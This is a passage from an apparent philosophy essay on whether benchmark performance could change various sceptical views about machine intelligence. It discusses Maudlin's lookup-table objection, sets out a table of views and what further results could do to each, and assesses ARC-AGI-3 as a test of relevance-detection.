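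Maudlin wouldn't accept this remedy. Another reader asked whether outstanding results alone could ever persuade him that a system unlike a human was intelligent. He said no, because a lookup table could produce the same output. He added that language models show an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being as large as the universe. The lookup table shows that good answers aren't enough, in principle, to prove intelligence. But a language model isn't such a table, and Maudlin assumes that it is unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

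### Views that better scores could change

If the sceptic had started with a probability of exactly zero, no test could have raised it. Some views about machine intelligence are similarly unaffected by evidence of performance, while others change in response to it.

| View | What further results could do |
|---|---|
| No machine yet decides well and learns over a wide enough range | Refute it, once people agree on how wide is enough |
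| A program can do only what its makers knew how to tell it | Weaken it, when a model works out rules that nobody gave it |
| Models only retrieve stored answers | Weaken it, if testers keep the problems secret and unlike earlier ones |
| Only living things can fully pick out what is relevant | Weaken it, if programs do as well as people where nobody has defined the options |
| Handling symbols is not understanding | Nothing, since Searle's room already answers perfectly |
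| Intellect belongs only to persons | Nothing, since the Vatican's note extends this to future systems that seem truly intelligent |
| An intelligent being must produce and maintain itself | Nothing, since no score changes how a server is organised |

ARC-AGI-3 is only a weak test of the claim about relevance. A model has to work out which shapes matter and what counts as winning, but the designers have already chosen the grid, the keys and the goal. No one has made such a selection for an engineer walking round a pumping station. A stronger test would put a model in charge of a real station for a year, with a camera it could aim and a budget for new sensors, and compare its results with the engineer's.

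People who hold one of the last three views don't need to dispute Astra's scores, but they also can't use a model's failures as support. A contributor to Leiter Reports describes models that could draw a possum but put the ear's label on the foot. That is evidence about how well those models handled pictures, but it doesn't support anyone who would have denied that the models understood anything even if every label had been right.
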